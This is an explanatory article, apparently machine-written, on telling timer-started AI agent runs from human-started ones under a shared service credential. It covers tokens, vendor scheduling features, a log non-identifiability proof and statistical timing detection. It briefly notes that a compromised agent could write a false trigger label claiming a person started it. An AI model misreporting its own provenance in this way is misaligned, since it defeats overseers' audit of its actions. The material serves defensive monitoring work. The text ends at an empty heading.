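# Telling scheduled AI agent runs from human-initiated sessions on a shared service credential

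## The same agent started by a clock and by a person

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose its next step and then acts on other systems, such as by searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. Often a person starts a run by typing a request. A timer can also start one at a set hour, or an event in another system can, such as a new email.

The agent reaches other systems by presenting a credential, a secret or token that proves which account it is using. If an organisation gives the agent the same credential for every run, those systems receive requests from the same account whether a timer or a person started the run. Their records may then contain nothing that distinguishes the two kinds of run. Security staff often have good reason to treat them differently, but have difficulty telling which is which at the receiving end.

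### Scheduled agents as a product feature

Unix administrators have long scheduled programs with cron, a utility that starts commands at set times. Companies that sell agents now include scheduling in their products. Fortune (2025) reported in January of that year that OpenAI was adding a feature called Tasks to ChatGPT for paying subscribers, who could ask, for instance, for an overview of the day's financial news at market close. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, free accounts can now schedule a task up to once a day, and eligible paid plans up to once an hour at exact times. On most paid plans, a user can also tie a task to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, where many programmers store and review code. These event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day per user.

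Anthropic launched its version as "routines" in its programming agent, Claude Code. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a job that runs "every night at 2am", takes the top bug from an issue tracker, attempts a fix and opens a draft for review. Anthropic has since renamed routines "scheduled tasks". According to its documentation, a task can be triggered by a schedule (at most hourly), an API call (a web request from another program) or a GitHub event, and one task can have all three triggers. Tasks run on Anthropic's servers by default, so the owner's laptop can be closed. Anthropic also offers local scheduled tasks, which run only while the desktop app is open and the computer is awake.

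Microsoft made the same change to Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents. Its older release notes describe agents that began work when a user asked a question or sent a message. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* also describes agents triggered by a new file, a completed task or the passage of time, and calls the time-based trigger a Recurrence trigger. A Recurrence trigger set to ten minutes sends the agent 144 messages a day, and Microsoft counts each one towards the customer's bill like any other message.

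Some of these scheduling features are still unfinished. Anthropic calls its cloud tasks a research preview, and OpenShift's *Scheduled Sessions*, which documents a similar feature for agents, describes schedules that do not yet run automatically. But its sample schedule is for a routine office task, a job named "weekday-triage" that is due at 9 a.m. every weekday to sort new issues and summarise priorities.

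### One agent, two starts

Suppose a software company has a triage agent that a scheduler starts every day at 02:00. The agent reads the support tickets filed since the last run, gives each one a priority, assigns it to a team and writes a summary for the morning. The on-call engineer sometimes starts the same agent by hand, for example when an outage brings in forty tickets in ten minutes. The company has registered one identity for the agent, `svc-triage`. This is a service principal, an identity that belongs to software rather than to a person. Many platforms call it a service account.

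The two runs differ only in whether the scheduler or the engineer's command starts the agent's process on a company server. The process then fetches the secret for `svc-triage` and sends it to an authorization server, which issues access tokens. An access token is a string that software presents in place of a password, usually for a limited time. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft of the standard that governs such tokens on the web, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on another site. She logs in to an authorization server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token for her photos, so she doesn't have to give the service her password.

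The triage agent's token has no such user behind it. The agent requests the token in its own name through the client-credentials flow, which Apereo's *OAuth Protocol Flow* describes as a way to obtain a token "outside of the context of a user". It then attaches the token to every call it makes to the ticket system. The ticket system, which is the resource server here, checks the token, carries out the request and writes a line in its access log. The calls between one start and the corresponding finish make up a session, but in a simple set-up like this one the session has no identifier of its own for the ticket system to record.

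The table shows two invented entries from the ticket system's log, one from each kind of run.

| Field | Run that the timer started | Run that the engineer started |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 September 2026, 02:00:41 | 15 September 2026, 14:37:12 |
| Principal | svc-triage | svc-triage |
| Token | ID 7f3c, subject svc-triage, may edit tickets | ID b91e, subject svc-triage, may edit tickets |
| Source address | 203.0.113.20 | 203.0.113.20 |
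| Client name | triage-agent/2.4 | triage-agent/2.4 |
| Action | Set priority of ticket 48112 to high | Set priority of ticket 48190 to high |

The principal matches because both processes used the same secret. The address matches because both ran on the same server; the engineer's laptop sent a start command to that server and never contacted the ticket system. The client name matches because the calling program sets it, and both runs used the same program. The actions look alike because both runs did the same job. The token IDs differ, but they would also differ between runs on two successive nights, since the agent requests a new token for each run and nothing in the token describes how the run began.

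The engineer presumably had to log in somewhere before issuing the start command, and the server that hosts the agent may have a record of it. That record is not passed to the ticket system, which receives a token that does not identify her.

The remaining clue is the time of the entry, which is useful but weak. A reader who knows that the agent is scheduled for 02:00 can infer that an entry at 02:00:41 probably came from the timer and that one at 14:37 probably didn't. But on-call engineers also work at two in the morning when there is an outage. Anthropic also warns that a run scheduled exactly on the hour can start several minutes late, so an entry at 02:06 may still have come from the timer.

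### Four separate questions

"Was that the bot or a person?" sounds like one question. For the triage agent it contains at least four:

- Which credential did the caller present? In both runs, a token that the agent obtained with the secret of `svc-triage`.
- Whose authority did the run use? The permissions of `svc-triage`, again in both, even if the engineer's own account in the ticket system has narrower or wider rights.
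- What triggered the run? A timer in one case, the engineer in the other.
- Was anyone attending, in the sense of being present and able to answer a question or a challenge? Nobody at 02:00. At 14:37 the engineer was, for as long as she stayed at her desk.

The log entries show which credential was used and, in this simple set-up, under what authority the agent acted, but not whether a clock or a person started the run or whether anyone was attending it.

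Identity specialists have put most of their effort into credential and authority. South (2025) treats these as two tasks in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login. The first is authenticating the agent software, and the second is authenticating the user and capturing what she has delegated to it. South points out that services today often log an agent's call on a user's behalf as if the user had made it herself, and recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent. Such tokens would help anyone who has to reconstruct an incident, but they would not show what triggered the run. A token that names the engineer and the triage agent could come from a run she asked for a minute ago or from one that a timer started today under a permission she gave in March.

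Claude Code already offers this combination. A scheduled task belongs to one person's account, and whatever it does through her connected services appears as her own action, even if a timer started the run while she was asleep. Code changes carry her GitHub username, and Slack messages go out through her linked account. By default, the branches the agent creates have names beginning with "claude/", which indicates that Claude did the work, but the prefix is the same whichever trigger started the run.

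Copilot Studio's event triggers long worked only with the credentials of the agent's maker, the employee who built it. If a colleague's file upload starts the agent, the run uses the maker's permissions, though the maker did nothing to start it. Microsoft warns that people who use such an agent might reach data through the maker's authorization. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio announces a public preview, from 30 July 2026, of triggers that run on the end user's credentials instead. The new option changes whose authority the run uses, but an event or a timer still starts it.

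### Cases that pull the questions apart

When an engineer opens the settings page of the 02:00 job and presses "Run now", the run uses the scheduled job's prompt, credential and configuration, but it is a human-initiated session because a person asked for it at that moment. This is common enough that vendors support it. Claude Code has a "Run now" button on each task's page and a command that does the same, and OpenShift has a separate command to trigger a scheduled session by hand. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that a maker in Copilot Studio tests a new trigger by picking the stored message from a past event and sending it to the agent. The agent then receives the same content that the event would have delivered. Software that infers the trigger from the job's name or the message the agent received will therefore mislabel some runs that people started.

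Whether that mistake does harm depends on what the label is for. One of Anthropic's own permission rules treats runs started by the schedule and by the "Run now" button alike. In Accept edits mode, either kind of run can usually publish a new page, visible only to the account's owner, without asking first, while a run started by an API call or a GitHub event has to ask. A plausible reason is that the owner controls the schedule and the button, whereas an API call or a proposed code change can come from someone else. This distinction is sensible, but it differs from the one between a clock and a person. A system that records only whether a human started the run could not support this rule or any other that depends on the particular trigger.

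A scheduled run can also look like a manual one. Because OpenShift's schedules do not yet fire automatically, its documentation advises users to have an outside scheduler call the same command an engineer would use to start an agent by hand, or the equivalent API. If the scheduler also logs in with the engineer's credentials, its runs will look manual even in the agent platform's own list of starts. Checking the platform's records shows how a run started only if timers and people reach the platform by different routes.

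Next, the engineer starts the agent on a backlog of three thousand tickets at ten to six and goes home. She triggered the run, but nobody is attending it. South describes a longer job, in which an agent spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. The login session of whoever started it will end long before the work does, so South argues that the agent needs a lasting identity distinct from that person's. This solves the problem of expiring tokens, but it also means that a job begun by a human request looks much like a scheduled one for most of its run.

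Attendance can also begin partway through a run. A Claude Code run started by a timer may stop at a permission prompt and wait. The owner can then open the session in a browser, answer the prompt and continue the conversation by hand. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks also pause when an action needs approval. Suppose the triage agent stops at 02:03 because it is about to close a ticket from the company's largest customer, and the engineer approves the step at 08:15. The timer still started the run, but a person is present for a while after 08:15. A run's trigger stays the same throughout, while attendance can change several times, so a label that the platform writes at the start can record the trigger but can't reliably record attendance.

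Anthropic makes a related distinction for the agent itself. When a scheduled task starts, the trigger shows only that an authorized session on the account stored the prompt earlier. The stored prompt authorizes the task, but it is "not live user input", and the agent may not treat it as consent to anything that comes up during the run.

Finally, a monitoring tool can start the triage agent when errors pass a threshold. Neither a person nor a clock starts this run. Anthropic suggests this use for its API trigger, with the text of the alert passed along. Events are often caused by a person, such as a customer who sends an email or a programmer who proposes a code change. But that person did not request an agent run and may not know that one happened, so it would be wrong to count the run as human-initiated because of them.

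Vendors' trigger categories are only a rough guide to whether a clock or a person started a run. Microsoft classes the Recurrence timer as an event trigger, a group it contrasts with triggers that require a user's input. A record that contains only the words "event trigger" would therefore cover both the 02:00 job and a newly arrived email. Anthropic's API trigger is even vaguer. Each task has its own bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, whether that is a deployment script, an alerting tool or an engineer typing at a command line. A record that contains only "Started through the API" therefore doesn't show who or what made the call.

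### What a risk policy needs the answer for

A risk policy allows, challenges, limits or blocks access according to who is calling and in what circumstances. The usual challenge is multifactor authentication, such as confirming a sign-in on a phone, which an engineer can do in seconds but a process started by a timer cannot. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities* lists this inability first among the differences between user accounts and software identities. When a Conditional Access rule applies to a service principal, it can only block access. Microsoft's blog post on access rules for AI agents reports the same limit for the identities Microsoft issues to agents, because they do not authenticate interactively. Approval prompts like those in ChatGPT and Claude Code reduce the difference, since a scheduled run can wait until somebody wakes up, but waiting is little better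 than failing for a job meant to finish by morning.

Because both kinds of run share one principal, the company has to apply the same rule to both. If it requires confirmation before `svc-triage` edits tickets, the nightly job stalls every time. If it exempts `svc-triage`, the engineer's runs skip a check she could easily have passed, and anyone who steals the secret skips it too.

The other reason to tell the two kinds of run apart is that each has its own normal behaviour. Suppose the nightly run changes about four hundred tickets between 02:00 and 02:10, while the engineer's runs change a dozen or so at unpredictable hours, and some weeks the engineer doesn't run the agent at all. (The numbers are invented, like the log.) Four hundred changes at three in the afternoon would be unusual for either the timer or the engineer. But the combined history of `svc-triage` includes both afternoon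 activity and ten-minute bursts of four hundred changes, so a detector that checks the hour and the volume separately would find nothing unusual about a thief who made four hundred changes in ten minutes one afternoon.

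## Why ordinary logs cannot settle who started a run

Suppose an investigator has learned of the thief's afternoon and wants to know which of the month's runs the timer started and which the engineer started. She can't tell from the ticket system's log, so she might add logs from the chat system and the document store, and traces, which link each request to the further requests it caused. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that adding more records of this kind does not help answer a closely related question.

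### The proof

Their question is about delegations. A delegation is a lasting grant of authority from a person or a service to an agent, for instance to summarise the fourth quarter's sales. The agent may use it over many hours and in many tools. Mishra and Sharad ask whether someone who holds all the logs can work out which actions belong to which delegation. They define four objects:

- `E` is the set of recorded events, such as reading a file or posting a message.
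- `R_causal` is the set of causal links between events, as traces record them.
- `attr` gives the attributes recorded with each event: actor, action, resource, outcome, time.
- `R_auth` assigns each event to the delegation under which it happened. It is hidden, because the usual logs don't contain it.

According to Proposition 2.1, if the attributes do not encode delegation membership, two different versions of `R_auth` are compatible with the same `E`, `R_causal` and `attr`. Someone who has only those three therefore cannot recover `R_auth`.

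Mishra and Sharad's example has one agent, two overlapping delegations (d1 and d2) and six events in two traces. They divide the events using two different rules, one that assigns d1 everything in trace A and another that assigns d1 everything the agent did in Google Drive.

| Event | Action | Trace | Delegation by trace | Delegation by tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Read in Drive | A | d1 | d1 |
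| e2 | Read in Slack | B | d2 | d2 |
| e3 | Read in Drive | A | d1 | d1 |
| e4 | Read in Confluence | B | d2 | d2 |
| e5 | Post in Slack | B | d2 | d2 |
| e6 | Write in Drive | A | d1 | d1 |

The last two columns of the example as printed are identical when they should differ, so the example doesn't make its point. Putting e6 in trace B would fix this. The first rule would then give e6 to d2 and the second would give it to d1, and nothing in the log would favour either rule.

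The full proof, in an appendix, doesn't depend on the example. It treats logging as a function that takes in everything about the situation and returns only what the logs keep:

`F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)`

If a log has at least two events and the set of delegations `D` contains d1 and d2, there is more than one way to divide the events between d1 and d2 so that each delegation gets at least one event. `F` returns the same output for every such assignment because it discards `R_auth`. For six events and two delegations, 62 such assignments fit the same log.

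### From delegations to triggers

The paper is about delegations, so applying this to triggers is an extension of it. Each run of the triage agent has a hidden value, either "scheduled" or "human-initiated". If no field in the ticket system's log depends on that value, the log is the same in both cases and cannot be used to tell them apart.

This condition is stricter than it looks, because a field can depend on the trigger without naming it. The time of an entry depends on the trigger whenever the timer runs at a fixed hour. For the triage agent, an entry at 02:00:41 never proves that the timer started the run, but if 02:00 is the only scheduled hour and the scheduler works properly, an entry at 14:37 does rule out the timer. The 14:37 entry still doesn't prove that the engineer started the run, since a thief with the secret could have left the same entry.

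Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas (2013), in *Quantifying Opacity*, call a fact about a run opaque if, for every run in which it is true, there is another in which it is false and which looks the same from outside. The fact is symmetrically opaque if its negation is opaque too. "The timer started this run" is opaque to a reader of the ticket log, but not symmetrically, because entries like the one at 14:37 rule out the timer. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, treats opacity as a protection against intruders, who should never be able to determine a secret with certainty. In the triage example, it prevents the company's own security staff from determining with certainty that the timer started a run.

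### Certain and probable attribution

Opacity prevents an observer from being certain, but the observer may still guess well. Bérard and colleagues describe a system in which 99 per cent of beeps follow a particular action by the server. An observer who guesses that action after each beep will nearly always be right. They therefore propose one measure of how often an observation settles the question outright and another of how reliable the information from observation is.

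Suppose that in one month the timer starts the triage agent 30 times, always at 02:00, and the engineer starts it six times, once at 02:00 during an outage. The engineer's other five runs leave log entries that the timer could not have produced. An investigator who attributes the remaining 31 runs to the timer is right 30 times, or about 97 per cent of the time. That is good enough for tuning an alarm, but it is a poor basis for deciding who closed a large customer's ticket during the outage, because the one wrong guess is about that run.

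Statisticians also use the word "identifiable" differently from Mishra and Sharad. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual definition, that a parameter is identifiable if different values of it lead to different probability distributions of the data. A parameter can meet this definition even when a single log fits two explanations. Suppose scheduled runs cluster at 02:00 and the engineer's runs are scattered over the day. Someone who knew how each kind was distributed and had enough entries could estimate what share of runs the timer started, without being sure about any particular run.

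Researchers in process mining, who reconstruct business processes from logs, have long made similar probable attributions. Their logs sometimes lack a case identifier, such as an order number, to show which entries belong together. Bayomie, Di Ciccio and Mendling (2022), in *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization*, infer the identifiers by searching for the grouping that best fits a model of the process and known constraints on the data. Helal and Awad (2020), in *Correlating Unlabeled Events at Runtime*, assign identifiers as entries arrive and attach a "trust percentage" to each assignment. Neither method contradicts Proposition 2.1, since both add information missing from the log. Both also need a fairly dependable model of the process, which is harder to supply for an agent that may take different steps each time it receives the same request.

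Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, make a more cautious argument about a different hidden fact, the agent's reason for each step. In one of their examples, an agent checks a database component in one run because it is working through every layer in order, and in another because of a code in an error message. The tool calls are identical. Vispute and Kadam argue that the reason can't in general be recovered afterwards faithfully and in a form that allows comparison across runs, but they don't claim that recovery is logically impossible. A run's trigger is a simpler fact than a reason, but the same caution applies whenever the log contains indirect clues.

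### Whether real logs lack the field

Proposition 2.1 is nearly true by definition, because Mishra and Sharad assume that the logs contain nothing about delegation membership and then conclude that nobody can recover it from the logs. The version for triggers has the same weakness. How much either result matters depends on whether real logs lack the relevant field, which varies with whose logs they are.

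Records from the place where the agent runs may well show what started a run. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces and other records of how software runs, has a convention for functions, which are programs that run on servers managed by a cloud provider. *Semantic conventions for FaaS spans* requires the record of each incoming call to a function to include the type of trigger. One of the standard values is "timer", and for timers the convention also recommends recording the schedule. If the company packaged the triage agent as such a function, the record of the 02:00 run would show whether a timer started it. However, the convention is still in development, and a function that answers a web request gets the value "http" whether a person or an outside scheduler sent the request.

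In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found comparable records in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. They installed it on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each of a series of actions. OpenClaw keeps a file that defines its scheduled jobs and a separate execution log for each job.

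*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes experiments in which scheduled tasks on OpenClaw agents often failed to fire, and people restarted jobs or messaged an agent to check its email. A scheduled job's log may therefore include runs that a person started, as with the "Run now" button.

Vispute and Kadam propose a run record with separate blocks for the trigger and the authority. In their example, the trigger is a ticket about a database failure, and the authority comes from the on-call team. Their design checks the agent's account of its tool calls against independent logs, but does not check the trigger this way.

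The ticket system has none of these records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the same split between companies, where the agent's vendor keeps detailed logs tied to accounts but whoever receives the agent's traffic has no efficient way to find the matching run. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, could be traced to OpenAI's agents only when the two companies' investigations connected.

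Inside one company, it can be easier to find out what started a run. The ticket system's entry for the 02:00 run includes the token ID 7f3c. If the agent's host recorded which run obtained that token and what started that run, an investigator can join the two sets of records to get the answer. The proof does not apply to the joined records because they contain a field that depends on the trigger.

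Such joins break easily. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a write that passes from a coordinating agent through two others to a tool. Every step has a valid identity, but the link to the task that a human authorised can be lost. A join also fails if the intermediate logs no longer exist or can't be searched, and OpenClaw writes its runtime logs to a directory for temporary files. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds that a log can cover an action without enough detail to reconstruct it, as when an entry records a database call but not the query. An entry that records a run but not its trigger is incomplete in the same way.

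### Whether a session number would be enough

Adding a plain session or task number to every log entry isn't enough to reconstruct delegations, according to Mishra and Sharad. An agent that hands parts of a job to other agents produces separate sessions in separate programs, and retries produce several sessions under one delegation. The number also doesn't show that one agent passed some of its authority to another, so an investigator can't retrieve a delegation together with everything that descended from it.

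Most of this matters less if the investigator only needs to know what triggered each session. If she can look up what started each of six sessions, she doesn't need to know that they belong to one delegation. For retries, the session number may even be a better identifier than the delegation. If the 02:00 run fails and the engineer starts it again at 08:15, both attempts may fall under the same delegation, but their separate session numbers distinguish the one started by a timer from the one started by a person.

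Lineage matters once agents start other agents. Suppose the triage agent passes forty billing tickets to a billing agent. The triage agent is the immediate cause of the billing agent's session, whether the timer or the engineer began the chain. An investigator can trace that session to the original start only if some system recorded the parent session or copied the trigger into the new one. A session number alone is not enough to identify the trigger. It has to link to a record of the start, or the platform has to label the session with its trigger when the session begins.

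Mishra and Sharad's remedy is a log schema, the Common Information Model, and a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway attaches a delegation identifier to each call and translates each tool's operations into common verbs such as read, write and share. Every event must include a time, an event identifier, a delegation identifier, the user who originated the authority, the agent, the tool and the type of action. The schema has no field for the trigger, so its records, like a token that names both user and agent, could be the same for a nightly run and one started by hand. A free-form field for labels could hold the trigger, but the scheduler or the agent would have to supply it, because the gateway handles the agent's calls and not its start.

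Standards for passing such values along already exist. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 observability*, a proposal for systems that run on Kubernetes, uses a web standard called Baggage to pass the delegating user's identifier from one call to the next. A trigger label could be passed the same way. Mishra and Sharad object that passing an identifier along doesn't settle who may issue it or what a missing one means. Both objections apply to trigger labels, since a compromised agent that writes its own label can claim that a person started it, and a policy that treats a blank as "human-initiated" will misclassify every scheduled run from software that doesn't yet send labels. Their gateway explicitly marks missing delegation context as unknown, which would be a sensible rule for missing trigger labels too.

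### How the guesses fared in simulation

Mishra and Sharad also measured how well investigators might reconstruct delegations without the identifier. They generated synthetic logs for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 3,000 runs of each of three workflows. In the first workflow, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results. In the second, agents start other agents, and in the third, an agent retries repeatedly after failures. Between 60 and 80 per cent of events had trace identifiers.

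They compared three ways of grouping events. The trace-only method (B0) groups events by trace, or by session or task number where the trace is missing. The time-window method (B1) groups events that occur within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other, using whichever window works best for the workflow. The hybrid method (B2) merges trace and session groups by time, user, agent instance and tool, and is meant to approximate what security teams do now. Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the log, so 1 is ideal. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method recovers.

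| Workflow and measure | Trace only (B0) | Time window (B1) | Hybrid (B2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads: median ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Parallel reads: median recall (5th percentile) | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Several agents: median ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Several agents: median recall (5th percentile) | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Repeated attempts: median ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
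| Repeated attempts: median recall (5th percentile) | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

These values are from the paper's results table. The table contradicts the paper's text, which attributes the 10,856 to the trace-only method and the 0.79 to the hybrid.

The trace-only results show that a method can be unambiguous and still wrong. For parallel reads it produces a single grouping but recovers only 6 per cent of the median delegation's events, because that delegation is split into 35 causally separate pieces. The hybrid's perfect recall is hard to interpret because Mishra and Sharad do not report precision, the share of events in a group that belong there, and a method that put every event into one group would also have a recall of 1. The ambiguity figures by definition depend only on the log, yet they differ between methods applied to the same log, so they must partly reflect the methods.

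The proposed schema scores a perfect 1 on both measures, but only for events that pass through the gateway, which covered about 80 per cent of calls in the synthetic runs. That score is true by construction, because the gateway writes the delegation identifier and the researchers take the correct answers from the same place.

A smaller test used real tool calls on a local system, with 50 runs of each workflow and about 70,000 events. The gateway added 247 bytes to a 341-byte record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95 per cent of calls. Mishra and Sharad caution that this overhead would probably rise in a large deployment.

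Both authors work at Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells log-analysis software, and Splunk's *Observability Challenges in Multi Agentic Environments* makes a similar case for tracing agents' work from end to end. Their affiliation doesn't affect the proof, which is short enough for a reader to check, but it is a reason for more care with the simulation. The authors chose the workflows and the competing methods, and set the parameters to expose particular failures. None of the three workflows varied what started a run, so the results give no error rate for guessing a trigger. Choosing between a timer and a person for one run may well be easier than assigning thousands of events to unknown delegations.

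## What timing and behaviour can reveal

Statisticians have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. An office computer contacts other machines all day, partly because somebody is using it and partly because its programs check for mail or changed files at regular intervals. Security staff want to model the two kinds of traffic separately because an intruder is easier to notice once the regular checks are removed. When the records have no field that distinguishes the two, researchers look for regular timing.

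### Testing a series for a period

*Filtering automated polling traffic in NetFlow data* (Heard, Rubin Delanchy and Lawson, 2014) examines a single address on Imperial College London's network that made about 2.6 million connections over 97 days. For each destination, the researchers divided the first week of contact into seconds and recorded 1 for a second with at least one connection and 0 for a second with none, which gave a series of 604,800 values.

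A Fourier transform measures how strongly such a series repeats at each frequency `f`. These strengths, `S(f)`, make up a periodogram. Heard and colleagues then applied a test that R. A. Fisher published in 1929, which compares the highest peak with the total:

`g = max S(f) / Σ S(f)`

Random connections spread their strength over all frequencies, so `g` stays small. A program that connects every 30 seconds produces a tall peak, and `g` rises. An analyst can use `g` to calculate how likely a peak that high would be in a series with no period.

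Recording each second as 1 if it had any connections and 0 if it had none keeps a few bursts from dominating the result. The computer contacted the ACM Digital Library 176 times, all in three bursts of a second or two, 64 and 48 seconds apart. Both gaps are multiples of 16, so when the researchers counted every connection, the test gave a highly significant period of 16 seconds, although there was no lasting schedule.

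Over 80 per cent of the connections went to destinations with a significant period. The periods ranged from 4 seconds to about 84 minutes, and the file-sharing service Dropbox had a period of just under 56 seconds. The remaining connections followed the working day much more closely than the full set had. This was the only check available, because nobody had labelled the connections as human or automatic.

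This method keeps or discards all traffic to a destination together, so it doesn't help with the triage agent. Because the agent makes all its calls to one ticket system under one principal, discarding the periodic traffic would discard the engineer's runs along with the timer's.

### Splitting a mixed stream

*Detecting periodic subsequences in cyber security data* (Price-Williams, Heard and Turcotte, 2017) separates a person's log-ons from automatic ones instead of discarding the mixed stream. It uses 58 days of log-on records from Los Alamos National Laboratory and concentrates on one user with 4,688 log-ons. After a person logs on, software rechecks the credentials at a fixed interval, and the events eventually stop until the next log-on. The method looks for where one regular sequence ends and another begins, then treats the first event of each sequence as the person's and the rest as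 automatic.

Price-Williams and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regularity. In fixed-phase polling, events fall near fixed, evenly spaced times, and one late event doesn't delay the next. In fixed-duration polling, the software counts each interval from the previous event, so delays add up. A cron job set for 02:00 is fixed-phase. A script that does its work and then sleeps for 24 hours is fixed-duration. If the script first runs at 02:00 and each run takes twenty minutes, it starts twenty minutes later each day and around noon after a month. An analyst who looked only for entries near 02:00 would lose track of it within days, though its intervals would still be regular.

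In simulations with known answers, the method found 96 per cent of the breaks when the data were fairly clean and 66 per cent when the timing was noisier and the records messier. It wrongly marked at most about one in a thousand of the other events. On the real log-ons, it attributed 169 events to the user, most of them between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m., with a spike in the first hour. (The paper puts automation at over 97 per cent of the user's log-ons, but 169 of 4,688 leaves 96.4 per cent.) These log-ons again had no true labels. Repeated runs gave nearly identical results, which is evidence that the method is stable but little evidence that it is accurate.

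This method would probably divide the ticket log into runs well. But it would attribute the start of every run to a person, including the one at 02:00, because it assumes that people start sequences and machines continue them. That assumption is reasonable for log-ons, but for agents it presupposes the answer to the investigator's question of who started the sequence.

A recorded marker would be better, if one existed. *Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times* (2017) also uses log-on records from Los Alamos, but keeps only the "interactive" event types, which imply a user at the computer. The log-on system recorded each event's type as it happened, so there is no need to infer anything about periods.

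### Folding the start times

Without a marker, the investigator can still split the log into runs and look for a pattern in the times of each run's first call. The usual first step is to convert each start time `t` to the remainder `x = t mod P`, where `P` is the suspected period. If `P` is a day, `x` is the time of day. Scheduled starts cluster at one value of `x`, while human-initiated starts spread out according to the person's habits.

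She can then fit a mixture of the two patterns:

`f(x) = θ·s(x) + (1 − θ)·h(x)`

Here `s(x)` is a narrow bell curve around the scheduled time, `h(x)` is the human's daily rhythm, and `θ` is the share of runs that the timer starts. A common fitting procedure begins with a guess at all three, works out how probably each start belongs to each pattern, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats until little changes. The probability that a person caused a start at time `x` is then

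`P(human | x) = (1 − θ)·h(x) / f(x)`

In the invented month described earlier, the timer started 30 runs and the engineer started six, so `θ` is 5/6. We assume that the timer's start times average 02:00, with a standard deviation of two minutes, and that the engineer is equally likely to start a run at any minute of the day. Both assumptions are simplifications. For example, a real scheduler runs late more often than early.

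| Start of the run | Probability that the engineer started it |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Under 0.1% |
| 02:06 | 6% |
| 02:08 | 67% |
| 02:10 | Over 99% |

The model switches from being nearly certain of one answer to being nearly certain of the other within ten minutes. It also almost rules out the engineer's run during the 02:00 outage, because it assumes her runs are spread evenly over the day. Six runs are too few to estimate her real habits, and outages can happen outside her usual hours anyway.

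Daily schedules add a difficulty that mostly didn't arise in the network studies. A program that contacts Dropbox every 56 seconds does so at all hours, unlike a person, so the time of day and the position within the 56-second cycle are separate clues, but for a job that runs once a day they are the same clue. People also repeat themselves daily, so a strong 24-hour period could come from a timer or from an engineer who starts the agent every morning. Only the narrowness of the peak separates the two. OpenShift's sample job, scheduled for nine every weekday, would run in the same hour that the Los Alamos user logged on most often.

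More frequent schedules are much easier to detect. A nightly job produces seven starts in a week, while an hourly task produces 168, including at night and on weekends, and a Copilot Studio agent on a ten-minute timer produces over a thousand.

### Inside a run

The analysis so far has used only the first call of each run, and later calls add little evidence about what triggered it. A nightly run that changes four hundred tickets leaves at least four hundred entries, but together they are closer to one piece of evidence about the trigger than to four hundred. Once the agent is working, the gaps between its calls depend on how fast the model responds, how long the tickets are and how busy the ticket system is, and these are much the same whether the timer or the engineer started the run.

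The pace and order of calls can still reveal much about which agent is calling. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with seven test pages and sent six web agents through it 30 times each, including agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Thirty people visited the same pages, and the researchers also ran three conventional crawlers. The site recorded request timing, TLS settings, HTTP headers, and mouse and keyboard activity.

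The researchers trained a classifier on each group of features and tested it on sessions not used in training. The last column below gives the F1 score for human sessions, which combines the share of human sessions the classifier found with the share of its "human" labels that were right. A perfect score is 1.

| Features | Accuracy over all classes | F1 for people |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.542 |
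| TLS settings | 76.7% | 0.966 |
| HTTP headers | 82.0% | 0.952 |
| Mouse, keyboard and page behaviour | 100% | 1.000 |
| All four | 100% | 1.000 |

The results for behaviour and for all four groups exclude the crawlers, which never touch the page's buttons. The set-up also contributed to the 100 per cent. Four of the six agents skipped the last test, a button with a delayed response, in all 30 of their runs, and the features included which pages a visitor had opened. All the people used a laptop belonging to the researchers. This kept their own addresses out of the data, but the TLS and HTTP features may partly reflect the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that might reveal the source, the F1 score for people fell to 0.836 for TLS and 0.938 for HTTP.

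Little of this helps with the triage agent. It calls the ticket system through an API, so there are no mouse movements to record. Its TLS settings and headers come from the same program on the same server however the run began. That leaves timing, which was by far the weakest group of features for recognising people, even though those people were clicking through the pages themselves. When an engineer starts the triage agent, the agent makes the requests, so her run should be even harder to recognise.

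Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, studied the narrower problem of identifying which language model is behind a visitor already known to be an agent. They had 14 models carry out 1,050 tasks each on Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and the intervals between them. Random guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. Their best classifier reached an F1 score of 96 per cent for the easiest model on one set of tasks and 45 per cent for the hardest on another. The most informative features measured timing, such as how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied.

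The harness, the software through which a model controls the browser, mattered as much as the model. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. Training on a mixture of both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. An analyst who profiles the triage agent should therefore expect to rebuild the profile whenever the company changes the software around the model, even if the model stays the same.

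### The argument from nondeterminism

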